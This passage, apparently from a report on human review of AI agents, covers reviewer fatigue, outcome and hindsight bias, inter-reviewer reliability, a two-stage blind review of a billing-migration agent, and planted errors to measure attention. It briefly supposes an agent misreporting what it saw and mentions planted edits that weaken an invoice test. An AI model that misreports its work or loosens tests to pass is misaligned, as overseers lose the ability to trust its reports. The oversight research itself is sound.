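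The evidence for fatigue is stronger than the evidence for a lasting loss of skill. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% fits fatigue within a session, but it doesn't measure what happens over months. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for the long-term effect largely on research into other kinds of automation, studies of people who use chatbots for tasks such as writing essays, and developers' own accounts. They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way.

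Anthropic responded to the problem by replacing most prompts with a classifier. Mitchell and colleagues accept automatic checks but also want to change how people review. For example, reviewers could record their own opinion before seeing the agent's recommendation, or judge a group of related actions together. Employers could rotate reviewers between tasks and choose people who don't benefit from approving the work. The tester study compared the classifier only with ordinary prompts, so it can't show how well people would do under these conditions. Mitchell and colleagues haven't tested their full set of proposals, and they acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

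### The same decision looks worse after a bad result

A reviewer who checks finished runs avoids the stream of prompts but may already know the outcome. Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result even when the result gives no new information about the decision's quality. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, demonstrated it with 20 students who rated medical decisions. In one case, a physician decided to go ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students' average rating of this decision was 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died.

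The students knew the risk in advance, so the patient's death didn't show that the physician had misjudged it. Baron and Hershey asked eight of them whether results should count, and seven said no. Those seven still gave higher ratings after good results. Results also affected how people rated gambles. In one case, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, although they knew that a fair roulette wheel had decided the result.

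In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a larger gap than in the original. Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most of these participants seem to have believed results should count. But the effect also appeared among those who said results shouldn't count.

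Experts show the same bias. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, had 112 anaesthesiologists rate the care in 21 cases in which a patient was injured. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points.

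*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) added a group of doctors who didn't learn the outcome. The table shows how many of the study's 191 Dutch doctors considered the care adequate in three of the cases.

| Case | Good outcome | No outcome given | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 88% | 84% | 44% |
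| Injury | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain | 24% | 8% | 5% |

For abdominal pain, a bad outcome changed the ratings far more than a good one did. For chest pain, a good outcome made more doctors accept poor care. In a fourth case, a headache that the patient's doctors had handled very well, the outcome made no significant difference. An overseer should therefore expect the most bias when the quality of an action is debatable.

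Asking reviewers to explain their grades may not stop the outcome from influencing them. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 supervisors graded trainee doctors who had failed to consider a second possible diagnosis. The average grade was 6.26 out of 10 if the patient recovered and 5.25 if the patient came to harm. The usual pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so the average grade for the same mistake was a pass or a fail depending on luck. About 97% of the supervisors' comments were about the trainee's process, even though the outcome had affected the grades. When the supervisors graded the trainees again after writing their comments, the scores didn't change significantly.

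### Results seem obvious afterwards

Hindsight bias makes a known result seem more predictable than it was. In Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), students read a short description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff ran similar tests with other events, often telling participants a false result. In all 24 comparisons, people who were told a result rated it more likely than people who weren't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In another experiment, people tried to answer as if they didn't know the result, but still overestimated how well they would have predicted it.

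Later attempts to reproduce this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists one success with 890 participants and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the result among 431 Brazilians. But *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that researchers have found the bias in many experiments and real settings. Plaum and colleagues found it in three of their four medical cases. In the abdominal pain case, doctors who knew of a bad outcome put its probability at 32%, compared with 15% for those who didn't.

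After a failed migration, the engineer may feel that anyone would have noticed the swapped dates. Warning the engineer about hindsight bias probably won't help. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, warnings have no discernible effect, but helping people reconstruct what they knew at the time might reduce the bias.

### How much expert reviewers agree

Two experts may also give the same work different grades even if neither knows the result. Researchers often measure reliability on a scale where 1 means differences between grades come entirely from the cases, and 0 means they come entirely from the reviewers and chance. In *Peer review of the quality of care*, reviewers agreed more about how patients had fared than about how well clinicians had treated them. None of the measures of treatment had a reliability above 0.40. Some reviewers were consistently harsher than others,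 and doctors graded differently from nurse practitioners. Similarly, in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, reviewers agreed well on whether a patient had suffered an adverse event, but much less on whether anyone could have prevented it.

Adding reviewers helps because their individual errors partly cancel out. If one reviewer's grades have reliability r, the average grade from k reviewers has reliability

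k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the reliability of a single rating is 0.40, two reviewers together reach 0.57 and four reach 0.73. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, four doctors rated how preventable each of 480 deaths had been. The reliability of a single rating was 0.14, probably in part because reviewers gave most deaths a rating of zero, which left few differences to measure. The study reports a reliability of 0.68 for four reviewers, but the formula gives 0.39. By the formula, reaching 0.70 would take 15 reviewers.

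The formula assumes that reviewers make independent errors. As with repeated votes by an automatic judge, averaging can't correct a shared mistake. Reviewers who discuss a run before grading it may also influence each other, which makes their agreement weak evidence that the grade is right.

Training and clear instructions may improve agreement. For *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, researchers recruited experienced doctors and gave them a day of training, written guidance and a structured form. Each doctor reviewed deaths only at hospital organisations where they had no previous connection. Reviewers also discussed every death that seemed avoidable with an expert. These discussions can correct false accusations, but they can't find avoidable deaths that the first reviewer missed. The billing firm should therefore also give some seemingly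 faultless runs a second review.

### Hold people to account for the process or the result

The firm also has to decide whether reviewers should hold an agent, or the person in charge of it, responsible for results or for process. Judging by results penalises bad luck, which judging by process avoids in principle. But experts agree less about process, and the supervisors in van Sassen's study let the result influence them even when commenting on the trainees' reasoning. The medical research therefore gives no simple reason to prefer one over the other.

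According to Baron and Hershey, results are fair evidence about a decision when the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a reason to deceive the reviewer about it. Results also help when similar decisions recur, because each one adds information about the true probabilities. A single result adds nothing to the evaluation if the reviewer already has all the information the decision-maker had.

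In the migration, the engineer should therefore judge action 12 mainly by what the agent had seen when it acted, provided the harness saved all of it. If the record is incomplete or the agent may have misreported something, a failed reconciliation is a good reason to investigate.

The firm faces the same problem when it evaluates its reviewers. Half of all migrations fail, so blaming the engineer for every approved run that fails would mostly punish bad luck and encourage needless rejections. Rewarding the engineer for approvals per hour would encourage careless review. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and rewarding good oversight instead.

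### A two-stage review for the migration

The 30-day wait makes it easy to hide the outcome from reviewers, because nobody knows it yet. If the firm reviews older runs, it should include successes and choose reviewers who haven't heard the results. Otherwise, a request to review a run would reveal that it had failed. The firm can select the runs with the random and risk-based draws it uses for audits, then follow this procedure:

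1. Two reviewers separately read the record up to an important action, such as action 12, without seeing anything that happened later. Later error messages could reveal the result.
2. Each reviewer grades the action from 0 to 10, gives a reason and estimates the chance that the invoices will reconcile. They then move on to the next important action.
3. The firm locks these grades and reveals the outcome when it arrives.
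4. Each reviewer can add a second grade, but can't change the first. Anyone who adds one must name the new fact that justifies it.
5. The reviewers compare their grades, and a third person examines any large disagreements.

A failed migration isn't a sufficient reason to change the grade of an action within it. Suppose a reviewer gives the date conversion at action 12 a 7, and the invoices later turn out wrong because the agent swapped the day and month. The reviewer checks the record again and finds that the agent had read the date 25/03 before choosing the conversion. That date shows that the day comes first, so the agent ignored evidence it had, which is a good reason to lower the grade to 3. If nothing in the record revealed the format, the 7 should stand, and the firm should tell future agents which format to expect.

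The firm can also compare the two sets of grades across many runs. If the second grades are usually lower than the first after failures and higher after successes, but reviewers rarely name a relevant new fact, outcome bias is the likely cause. The firm should then rely on the first grades.

Recording a grade in advance may not stop a reviewer from later thinking that the result was obvious. In *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, Rubin describes a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues of 351 researchers who had presented posters at conferences. Some had registered their plans before seeing their results, but this had almost no relationship with how expected the results seemed to them afterwards. The study relied on self-reports and didn't assign anyone to register, so it is weak evidence about cause. But even if reviewers change their minds about how predictable the failure was, the firm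 still has their original grades.

### Plant known errors to measure attention

To find out what share of errors reviewers catch, the firm can plant some in copies of the records, but never in the live billing system. For example, it could add a script that leaves out refunds or an edit that widens the permitted error in the invoice test. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 60%, plus or minus about 21 percentage points. With 100 planted errors, the margin falls to about 10 points. The firm can then use the measured rate in its audit calculations instead of assuming that auditors notice half of the violations.

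The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because reviewers who learn to recognise them will appear more attentive than they are. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss errors could be given a break, a different task or more training. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to evaluate staff, and that reviewers may start working to score well on the measure.

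Planted errors can also show how much a second reviewer adds. If each reviewer misses 40% of the errors and their mistakes are independent, only 16% of the errors will get past both. If 35% get past both, the reviewers are missing nearly the same errors. A third reviewer with the same background would then probably add little, and the firm would do better to use a different kind of check, such as a program that compares the new invoices with a past month's correct ones.
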